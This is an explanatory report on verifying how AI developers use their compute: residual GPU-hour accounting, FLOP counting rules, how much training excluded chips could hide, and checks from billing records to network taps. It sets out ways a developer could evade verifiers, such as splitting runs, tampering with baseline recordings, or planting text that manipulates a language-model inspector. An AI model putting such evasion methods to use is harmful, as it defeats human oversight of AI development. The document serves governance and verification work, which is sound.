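The percentage of compute spent on each activity depends on the total counted. Suppose the invented developer promises to spend no more than 20 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, and its report shows 76,000 of 380,000 H100-equivalents used for that purpose, which is exactly 20 per cent. If the 100,000 installed chips outside the report were used only for capabilities research, the true figure would be 176,000 out of 480,000, or 37 per cent, yet an auditor who checked every job in the report would find no mistake.

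Lifland concludes from this kind of problem that a verifier has to establish that the compute auditors can see is allocated as claimed and that there are no hidden uses beyond it. He applies this even to rules that don't mention compute. If a rule requires a company to monitor its AI agents, for example, the company could switch off the monitoring on hidden chips. If a rule requires approval before a training run, the verifier has to know that the company isn't doing the run without approval on unmonitored chips.

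This argument is strongest for claims about a whole company. A narrower claim needs less evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared workloads ran on a particular cluster. A verifier could accept that proof without knowing about the operator's other clusters, but could not use it to conclude anything about them.

Some rules may not need a full classification of jobs. To enforce a delay in large training runs, a verifier might only need to rule out very large jobs, without checking whether a small one was safety research. Lifland partly allows for this objection. He argues that even if such a delay didn't need a VCAD, companies would keep developing better methods in the meantime and could make a sudden leap once the runs resumed. Slowing that research would require the finer classification. He reports medium confidence in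 the overall argument.

### Subtracting what the verifier can confirm

With a boundary and a set of logs, the verifier can work out how much computing time remains unexplained:

residual GPU-hours = installed GPU-hours − verified use − verified idle time

The 380,000 H100-equivalents in the developer's report provide 273.6 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the logs show 250 million hours of use, and the verifier confirms 240 million of them, along with 20 million hours of idle time. The residual is 13.6 million GPU-hours, or 5 per cent of the total, which is about what 19,000 chips could provide in the month. Of these hours, 10 million are logged as use, for which the verifier can look for better evidence, and the other 3.6 million are unexplained.

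Idle time needs evidence just as use does. If the verifier accepted the company's word for it, the company could report any job it wanted to hide as downtime.

The result is negative if the confirmed jobs add up to more than 273.6 million hours. In that case, the company might have logged some jobs twice, or it might have more chips than it declared. The verifier should investigate this surplus as seriously as a shortfall.

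If the report expanded to cover all 480,000 installed chips, the total would rise to 345.6 million GPU-hours. With no new evidence about use, the residual would rise from 13.6 million to 85.6 million. The developer would look worse for disclosing more, even though its chips had done the same work. A regulator who judged companies by the residual alone would reward them for drawing a narrow boundary, so any comparison should list the excluded hours alongside the residual.

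According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator that has accounted for its chips in this way would argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. That argument depends on an accurate estimate of how many chip-hours a violation would take.

### Declared FLOP and performed FLOP

The equation uses GPU-hours because chips that repeat calculations to save memory perform more FLOP than the developer may declare. The size of the difference depends on how the model is trained.

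For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (a number that training adjusts). A backward pass then calculates how to change the parameters, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

Developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward step and calculate them again when the backward step needs them. If the chips repeat the whole forward step, the total rises to about 8 × N × D.

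For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the developer could declare 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.6 × 10^25. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run would take 11.1 million GPU-hours. A verifier who started from the declared figure and assumed the same 40 per cent would expect 8.3 million GPU-hours and would have 2.8 million left to explain.

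The chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak if only the necessary operations are counted, and at 40 per cent if all operations are. A developer that declares a FLOP total should therefore state which operations it includes and give the utilisation on the same basis. The verifier can then subtract the declared chip-hours from the chip-hours available, and use the FLOP total to check that the declared hours are plausible.

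The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving repeated operations and discarded branches (versions of the model that the developer trained and then abandoned) out of a model's training compute. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions would let developers omit large parts of the work.

The objection to excluding this compute is more convincing for discarded branches than for repeated operations. Repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't improve the model, and counting it would give two identical models different totals if only one was trained that way. Training several versions and keeping the best one does improve the result. Under a rule that excludes discarded branches, a developer that trained five versions at 4 × 10^24 FLOP each could report 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though the five runs together used 2 × 10^25.

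### Counting everything behind one model

A VCAD covers one company's chips during one period. Laws with a training-compute threshold require a total for one model, whose compute may be spread over several periods and companies. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for calculating that total.

The central rule is to count all the compute the developer spends on developing the model, including compute for preparing data and for training other models that contribute to it. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a more capable "teacher". The student can become very capable with little training of its own because it learns from a model whose training already used a lot of compute, and counting only the student's training would leave that compute out.

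Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. V3 relied heavily on distillation from the company's R1 model, but the figure didn't include training R1, and DeepSeek hadn't published R1's costs. If a law exempted teacher models, a developer could put most of its compute into a teacher that it never released and declare only the student, which took less compute to train.

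Two of the principles allow exemptions. Developers needn't count the compute behind open models and datasets they obtain from others for free, partly because the amount is often impossible to find out and partly because everyone else has the same resources. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, regulators may want to count the compute behind anything that developer released in, say, the previous six months. Developers may also leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as by removing child sexual abuse material from training data, provided the work doesn't make the model more capable.

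Companies in a formal partnership count as one developer. If the invented developer and its partner worked together on a model, they could not stay below a threshold by splitting its training evenly between the joint venture's 40,000 chips and the developer's own site.

Under the remaining principles, developers may use reasonable estimates but must justify them, along with any exemptions, in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, since a developer that buys a service may know only its price. They should also update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly.

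Some cases will remain unclear, such as compute spent on basic research that may help several later models. Casper and colleagues don't offer a formula for dividing that compute among the models. They rely on the itemised report to show how the developer handled it.

Comparing the compute count for one model with a set of VCADs tests both. If a developer says that training a teacher model took 20 million GPU-hours on its own chips last spring, those hours should appear in its logs for that period. If the logs show 35 million GPU-hours spent training the teacher, the developer would need to explain the other 15 million.

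## How large a training run fits in the capacity left out

A verifier who knows roughly how many chips an attestation omits can work out the largest training run they could support. The calculation uses the formula given earlier:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). About 3,250 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time, and about 32,500 would reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the California and New York laws.

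On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours and 10^26 takes about 70 million, so verifiers who keep their accounts in GPU-hours can convert them directly to FLOP. The 13.6 million GPU-hours that the invented developer's verifier could not confirm in one month would be enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Those hours may be short gaps spread over thousands of chips, which would be of little use for training, but from the total alone the verifier can't rule out a run above the EU's threshold.

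### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at an H100, 40 per cent utilisation and 90 days.

| Assumption changed | FLOP per chip | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| 30 per cent utilisation | 2.3 × 10^21 | 4,330 | 43,300 |
| 50 per cent utilisation | 3.8 × 10^21 | 2,600 | 26,000 |
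| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^21 | 9,750 | 97,500 |
| 270 days | 9.2 × 10^21 | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| A100 chips | 9.7 × 10^20 | 10,300 | 103,000 |
| B200 chips | 7.0 × 10^21 | 1,430 | 14,300 |

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its model database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs. A cautious verifier should assume the top of that range, because a run needs fewer chips at higher utilisation. Better software can also make installed chips faster. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software tuning made Nvidia's systems 20 to 85 per cent faster, depending on the model, in the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed.

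Duration has a larger effect and no fixed limit. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months (with a range of 6 to 14) are a poor investment, because a developer that started later would have better chips and methods. But Epoch AI assumes a company is free to choose its hardware, and one with access to only a few chips might accept a longer run.

The H100 can perform 8-bit operations up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts both equally when it totals training compute. A verifier who assumed 16-bit training could therefore underestimate the total for an 8-bit run by up to half.

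### The 120,000 excluded chips

The invented developer's report leaves out 120,000 H100-equivalents in a colocation hall, a joint venture and a delivery not yet installed. If they all ran at the speed and utilisation assumed above, they would perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 37 times the EU's threshold. The last column below uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists.

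| Group | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Days to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation hall | 60,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 49 | 244 |
| Joint venture | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 73 | 366 |
| Newly delivered, once installed | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 146 | 731 |
| All three as one cluster | 120,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 24 | 122 |

The excluded chips would have been a very large stock a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s for all its work at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, the five leading developers each used between about 615,000 and 1.7 million. The excluded chips would be a fifth of the smallest of those fleets and 7 per cent of the largest.

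A small error in counting a large fleet can matter as much as leaving chips out of the report. Suppose the developer expands its report to cover all 500,000 chips, and the verifier's check has an error of 6 per cent (the next section gives the source for this figure). That error equals 30,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 98 days.

The verifier can also work backwards from the size of a training run to the accuracy the check needs. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP on this fleet within 90 days, the error must be below 6.5 per cent, so an error of 6 per cent is just small enough. Ruling out the same run over a full year requires an error below 1.6 per cent, and ruling out 10^25 FLOP in 90 days requires one below 0.65 per cent. Smaller companies are easier to check because the same percentage error leaves out fewer chips. On a fleet of 50,000 chips, an error of 6 per cent is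 3,000 chips, too few to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

### What frontier runs use now

While the legal thresholds stay fixed, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run would now take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The excluded chips would need more than three years to complete a run of that size.

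However, the trend is based on the largest training runs, and the best models have often come from smaller ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. The excluded chips could do the computation estimated for GPT-5 in 16 days.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. The limit includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the claim covers "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

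If Anthropic's statement is right, an owner with methods as good as Anthropic's could use the 30,000 chips in the counting error to train a model comparable to some of this year's leading ones in a little over three months. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the figure. Anthropic had also given only an upper limit in March 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (message reproduced in Willison, 2025).

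There may be no reliable public estimate of training compute for closed models released in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports searching for one without success. Epoch AI's summary page still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but this may be out of date. The same page names a data centre in New Carlisle as the largest in the world, and Epoch AI has since listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest instead.

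Even good estimates of training compute have wide margins. Epoch AI allows for its estimates to be off by a factor of three in either direction in its most confident class, and by a factor of 31 in its least confident class, which includes GPT-4. If the Grok 4 estimate is in the most confident class, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The excluded chips would need 41 days for the low figure and a year for the high one.

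The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce it about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^26 in a year. An exclusion that seems harmless when the auditor signs may therefore matter by the next report.

### Whether the chips could work as one

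The 122-day figure assumes that all 120,000 chips work together as one cluster, but different companies run them at different sites. If slow links between the sites halved utilisation to 20 per cent, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 244 days.

A joint run across distant sites is possible. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it technically feasible to connect very large data centres for a single run. In May 2026, Rahman found that sites each below a proposed registration threshold could together exceed a training threshold, although the cost would rise with the size of the run. Rahman recommended countermeasures such as chip tracking.

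The developer may not need to connect its sites, because the colocation hall alone could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 244 days. That is within the nine months that Epoch AI considers worthwhile for a training run.

Memory is a further constraint. According to Hardwareluxx, large models often don't fit in the memory of one chip or even one server, so developers spread them over many, and performance depends on how well the network, memory and software work together. A count in H100-equivalents doesn't show these differences. If the hall held A100s, its 60,000 H100-equivalents would be about 190,000 chips, all needing space, power and network links. A verifier should ask for the chip models and the network design as well as the total.

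The 20,000 newly delivered chips can't be used until they are installed, but a short delay hardly changes the result. If they entered service after 30 days, the excluded chips would together perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days instead of 3.7 × 10^26. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a run with some engineering effort. If the 20,000 chips remained uninstalled for all 90 days, the total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

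The partner in the joint venture runs the machines and would presumably notice if the developer kept all 40,000 chips busy for months. The partner may also want some of the chips for its own work. A verifier who therefore judged an undisclosed run there unlikely, and who also left out the uninstalled chips, would still have to consider the hall. Its 60,000 chips could perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than Anthropic says most of its 2026 models needed.

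### The experiments and staff behind a run

Before the final run of a frontier model, researchers also test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6 per cent and 12.3 per cent at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai respectively. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

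This would severely limit a new company with 120,000 H100s and no other compute. The chips would provide about 1.05 billion GPU-hours a year. If the company spent 10 per cent of those hours on the final run, roughly OpenAI's share, the run would total 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At MiniMax's share, it would total 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published methods or train on the output of more advanced models. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

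The limit is much weaker for the invented developer, which has 380,000 chips inside its report. It may have done most of the experiments on those chips as ordinary research, and it already employs people who know how to train a large model. In that case, the excluded chips would be needed only for the final run. The need for experience and staff is therefore a good reason to doubt that a property company with a hall full of GPUs is secretly training a frontier model, but it offers little reassurance about an established AI developer.

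### Why one large run is a poor measure

The calculations so far cover whether the excluded chips could complete one large run. That made sense when pre-training used nearly all of a model's compute. No agreed standard defines what "training compute" includes, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. It treats a compute threshold as a filter to identify models that need further scrutiny, since compute doesn't measure risk precisely.

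OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much such a measure can miss. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but very likely took less compute to train. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and post-training became far more productive.

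Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance. At $2 per GPU-hour and under the assumptions above, total compute would fall from about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^25, from above California's threshold to below it. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate, and adds that GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included.

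OpenAI's published figures on how well its base models (models before post-training) predict text support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi sees little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3, so large runs are still important.

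Reinforcement learning may also take a growing share of compute as budgets rise. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent to 28 per cent across the budgets tested. Frontier models are much larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Excluded chips could therefore contribute to a frontier model without being used for a large training run. They could generate attempts for reinforcement learning, write training data or test new methods, while the final run used chips that the report covers. Slow links between the hall and the joint venture would matter less for these jobs than for pre-training.

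H100-equivalents can also understate what newer chips contribute to such work. Colossus 2 has about 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and counts as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.7 per chip. But Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 for running AI agents, according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The eightfold figure is theoretical, and in a test with one model, the GB300 produced about half the output Epoch AI had predicted.

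A developer can make this work visible by reporting each stage separately. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, does so using the EU's hardware-based method. Each reinforcement learning stage used an extra 32 B200s to run a model that scored the attempts, and the developer counted these GPUs separately for the whole stage. It measured utilisation while training the small model and assumed the same values when estimating the large model's compute. An auditor could test that assumption against the large model's logs.

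Counting only FLOP can make reinforcement learning look smaller than it is, because chips run at low utilisation while generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At 10 per cent, the 120,000 excluded chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is below California's threshold, even though the chips would have run for 259 million GPU-hours. An attestation should therefore give excluded capacity in GPU-hours as well as FLOP.

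## How to check that reported compute was used as stated

The verifier confirmed 240 million of the 250 million GPU-hours in the hypothetical developer's logs for one month. To confirm a GPU-hour, an auditor has to compare the log with other evidence of what the chip was doing. The table lists five kinds of check, from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What the auditor collects | What the auditor compares it with | What it can catch | What it exposes |
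|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and scheduler records | Chips reserved, hours used, names of customers or job owners | The company's log and the installed hardware | Missing or duplicated hours | Who used how much |
| Workload classification | Power use, chip activity, traffic between machines | The pattern expected for the declared type of work | Training logged as inference | Hints about how a customer works |
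| Inspection of sampled jobs | Code, data and transcripts | The job's description in the log | Mislabelled research | The contents of the sampled jobs |
| Re-running part of a job | Model, inputs, software and settings | The output that the company recorded | A false account of the job | The model itself, unless the re-run is isolated |
| Recording network traffic | Fingerprints of data entering and leaving the machines | Data that the company produces later | Altered records, and jobs missing from the log | Little data, but the equipment sits inside the building |

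### Billing and scheduler records

Cloud providers already hold the evidence for the simplest check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) reports that providers record what hardware each customer uses and for how long, so they can bill for it. Many also record power use, network traffic and chip activity to keep their machines running well. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing data.

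These records show whether a large training run was possible. A customer who rented 200 H100s for 90 days could not have reached 10^25 FLOP, even at the chips' full speed. A customer who rented 20,000 H100s joined by fast links for the same period could have, and the auditor would need more evidence to find out whether it did.

The check is weaker where the developer runs its own machines. For the invented developer's 180,000 rented chips, the cloud provider's bills are evidence the developer didn't produce. At its own site, the developer controls both the log and the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, so agreement between the two proves little. An auditor could compare the scheduler's record with the site's electricity use, which would at least show whether chips recorded as idle were drawing a lot of power.

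### Recognising training from its pattern

Workload classification means working out what type of job a chip is running without reading the code or data. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, move data between machines in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet.

Heim and colleagues cited a 2022 study by Weiss and others, in which classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy at telling apart ten model architectures. The study used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has records from more than 3,000 GPU jobs. Its result doesn't show how well the classifiers would separate training from inference. Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, with more uniform software than a real data centre would have.

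A classifier with a 5 per cent error rate could still be too inaccurate. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are large undisclosed training runs. The classifier would probably find nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 500 other jobs.

A more recent experiment directly addressed training that an operator tries to hide. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours, using a coil that senses current from outside the wire. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work (inference and idling) and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

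The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One alarm is too few to estimate a rate. But if each of the 380,000 chips reported by the hypothetical developer had a monitor that raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the auditor would receive about 43,000 false alarms an hour. Since a large training run uses thousands of chips together, the auditor might respond only when many monitors raised alarms at once. Nobody has yet shown how well that would work.

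The method also depends on the operator recording the permitted work honestly. Kimpson found that if the operator trained a model during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work. An auditor would therefore have to supervise the recording and choose the jobs. A recording that only left out idle time was easy to detect, because the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time.

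### Jobs divided among accounts

A developer might split a training run among jobs, accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Banks face a similar problem when customers break up large payments. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud providers look for such runs in two stages.

In the first stage, the provider checks each job against limits on the total operations its chips could perform, the operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. The provider treats a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations per job when the reporting threshold is 10^26, so that the provider can still detect the parts of a training run split into smaller jobs.

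In the second stage, the providers pool their records, and someone adds up each customer's suspected training jobs. The total includes jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging data. If the total exceeds the reporting threshold, an inspector looks more closely.

Seferis and Fist conclude that this would detect every form of splitting and disguise they considered, except a run whose parts could train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Nobody had shown that such a run works at frontier scale. Their main argument is that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs.

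They reached these results by reasoning from assumptions, without testing the method on real or simulated jobs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that the providers know who their customers are and share records, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. The method would miss a developer's own data centre unless it reported as a provider does. Heim and colleagues would address this by applying the same duties to companies that supply their own compute.

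The method would also flag a lot of ordinary work. At full theoretical speed, 13,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a company that served customers with that many chips for a quarter could face an inspection without having trained anything. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. Their method is a reasonable way to choose whom to inspect, but a flag is weak evidence of a violation.

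### Inspecting a sample of jobs

To find out whether a job labelled "safety research" was safety research, someone has to look at its code and data. A random sample keeps the work manageable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the chance of finding at least one false record:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

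If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If 0.1 per cent are false, it takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so sampling is a relatively small burden for large companies.

The formula gives every record an equal chance of selection, which suits customers' requests better than training jobs, because a training run might be one record among millions. Dean and Larsen's sample avoids this problem by weighting records by compute.

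Suppose the invented developer completed a run of 10^25 FLOP within the month and logged it as a safety project. The run would take about 7 million H100-hours, or 2.8 per cent of the hours in the log. Thirty draws would have a 57 per cent chance of selecting the run, and 100 would have a 94 per cent chance.

The inspector also has to recognise what the job was. AI models could do some of this work. Cankaya describes a system, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits what the model can reveal, but text planted in the files might manipulate its answer.

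Sampling can deter cheating even if it doesn't catch every case. Cankaya's rule, which comes from cryptography, is that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. The deterrent is weaker if the company can plausibly blame a false record on a software fault.

### Re-running part of a job

An auditor can test a log entry by repeating part of the job. For inference, the auditor gives the same model the same input and compares the output with the recorded one. For training, the auditor starts from a saved intermediate version of the model, repeats the training up to the next saved version, and compares the result with that version.

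A match shows that the declared job produces the declared output, but the chips could also have done other work, so the auditor should compare the logged computing time with the time the job needs. If the log gives 1 million GPU-hours for a job, and repeating 1 per cent of it on the same kind of chip takes 6,000 GPU-hours, the whole job should have taken about 600,000. The company would then have to explain the other 400,000.

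The main technical objection is that an honest operator could fail an exact comparison, because rerunning the same computation can give different results. Chips round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the hardware, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together.

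Cankaya replies that the operator can record these details along with the exact model. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes, and the log can store it as one whole number. Cankaya reproduced the original rounding this way for Qwen3 4B, a small language model. Another approach is to accept small differences and test statistically whether the declared model could have produced the output.

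*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, is less optimistic. It warns that developers may have to redesign their models and the surrounding software to remove sources of randomness. A test on a small model whose operator wants the check to succeed can't settle this disagreement. A trial on a large commercial service under normal load would be much better evidence.

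According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers also still need tests for code and data designed to pass a partial re-run of training.

### Recording traffic between rivals

The checks so far rely on records that the company or its cloud provider keeps. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and designed a system for states that trust neither each other's records nor each other's chips. It would work as follows:

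1. The operator groups its AI servers into units that can communicate with the outside only through monitored links.
2. A network tap, a device that copies passing data, computes hashes of the data and sends only these fingerprints to the verifier.
3. The operator receives the same hashes, checks that the tap sent nothing else, and keeps the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside the data centre.
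5. At least three sets of computers check the data and re-run the work. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. If they agree, a short result leaves the room, such as a list of the hashes that raised a problem.

The operator can't alter the data after step 2 without detection, because the hashes would no longer match. If it can't produce the data for a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate.

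Both sides need to trust only certain simple parts, such as a fibre splitter, in which two strands of glass touch. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope, but nobody has an accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaws.

The design suits inference better than training. A unit for inference might contain a few hundred chips and need little outside communication. For training, the unit might have to include the whole cluster, or the verifier would have to tap the much faster links between the machines.

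Cankaya calls the design a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. Similar taps already monitor stock exchanges and telephone networks, but nobody has made the hard-wired device that would remove hidden messages from the traffic. Engineers are still studying whether simple splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links. The system would also need guards, cameras and defences against radio signals and other ways around the tap.

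The design covers only facilities that the verifier already monitors, and doesn't track chips or search for unknown data centres.

### Letting inference through but not training

Lucid Computing proposes strictly limiting the chips' outside communication, which is simpler than examining their work. The limit could still allow inference, because exchanging text with customers takes little data. It could also make large training runs impractical, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data.

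In Lucid's example, the operator divides its chips into racks of 72. A device limits each rack's traffic to 1 gigabit a second in each direction, at least twice what Lucid expects the most demanding inference to need. A router also sends each request to a random rack, so the racks can't easily work together.

Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters under these limits would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. A run of 10^27 FLOP that would take about 32,000 chips three months without the limits would need more than 11 million chips to finish in the same time under them.

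The figure warrants caution because Lucid had an AI model produce the analysis, and because the result depends on the bandwidth limit chosen. At 10 gigabits a second, the penalty would fall to 35. Lucid has not finished a prototype, and nobody has tried to defeat the system in a test.

The 60 trillion parameter figure is ten times Lucid's estimate of the size of a current frontier model, and Lucid acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than today's largest. The limits also wouldn't stop the racks from generating reinforcement learning attempts for a model being trained elsewhere.

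The rules would also restrict legitimate work. Each rack could only answer requests, so web searches and code would have to run on other machines, and engineers could no longer debug programs or fine-tune models on the racks. A developer could accept this in a hall that serves customers, but its research clusters would need a different check.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification because no single check covers everything. Each layer should provide evidence largely independent of the others. The proposal covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

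| Layer | How it would check | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some features are on sale, but not for this use |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and testing |
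| Analogue sensors | Power and other measurements show whether declared jobs add up to the expected total | Needs sensors and separate trusted computers | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of those involved | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully | Mostly ready |
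| National intelligence | Agencies gather information by their own means | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use |

The layers are combined so that a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. However, the network taps and analogue sensors both need small computer clusters that the two sides can trust, and both may rely on re-running jobs. An undiscovered flaw in how jobs are re-run could therefore weaken two layers at once.

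The proposal concludes that states could start using the layers that rely on people fairly soon, but could probably get around the technical ones until research has advanced a good deal. Kimpson's experiment is a step towards working analogue sensors, though it was on a much smaller scale than a data centre.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) also finds that the technical tools are not ready. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting down data centres, and that better tools would allow them to reopen. He is not an expert and used AI heavily in his research, but his view matches what the designers say about their own systems.

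A company audit can start sooner because the auditor needn't assume a hostile state is trying to deceive it. Billing records and sampled inspections under a confidentiality agreement require no new technology.

### The cost of checking

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. Sampling makes these limits easier to meet, but the cost of each check still matters, and cryptographic proofs are the most expensive.

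A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. Verifiers could use such proofs in place of the isolated computers in MIRI's design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic and its partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters.

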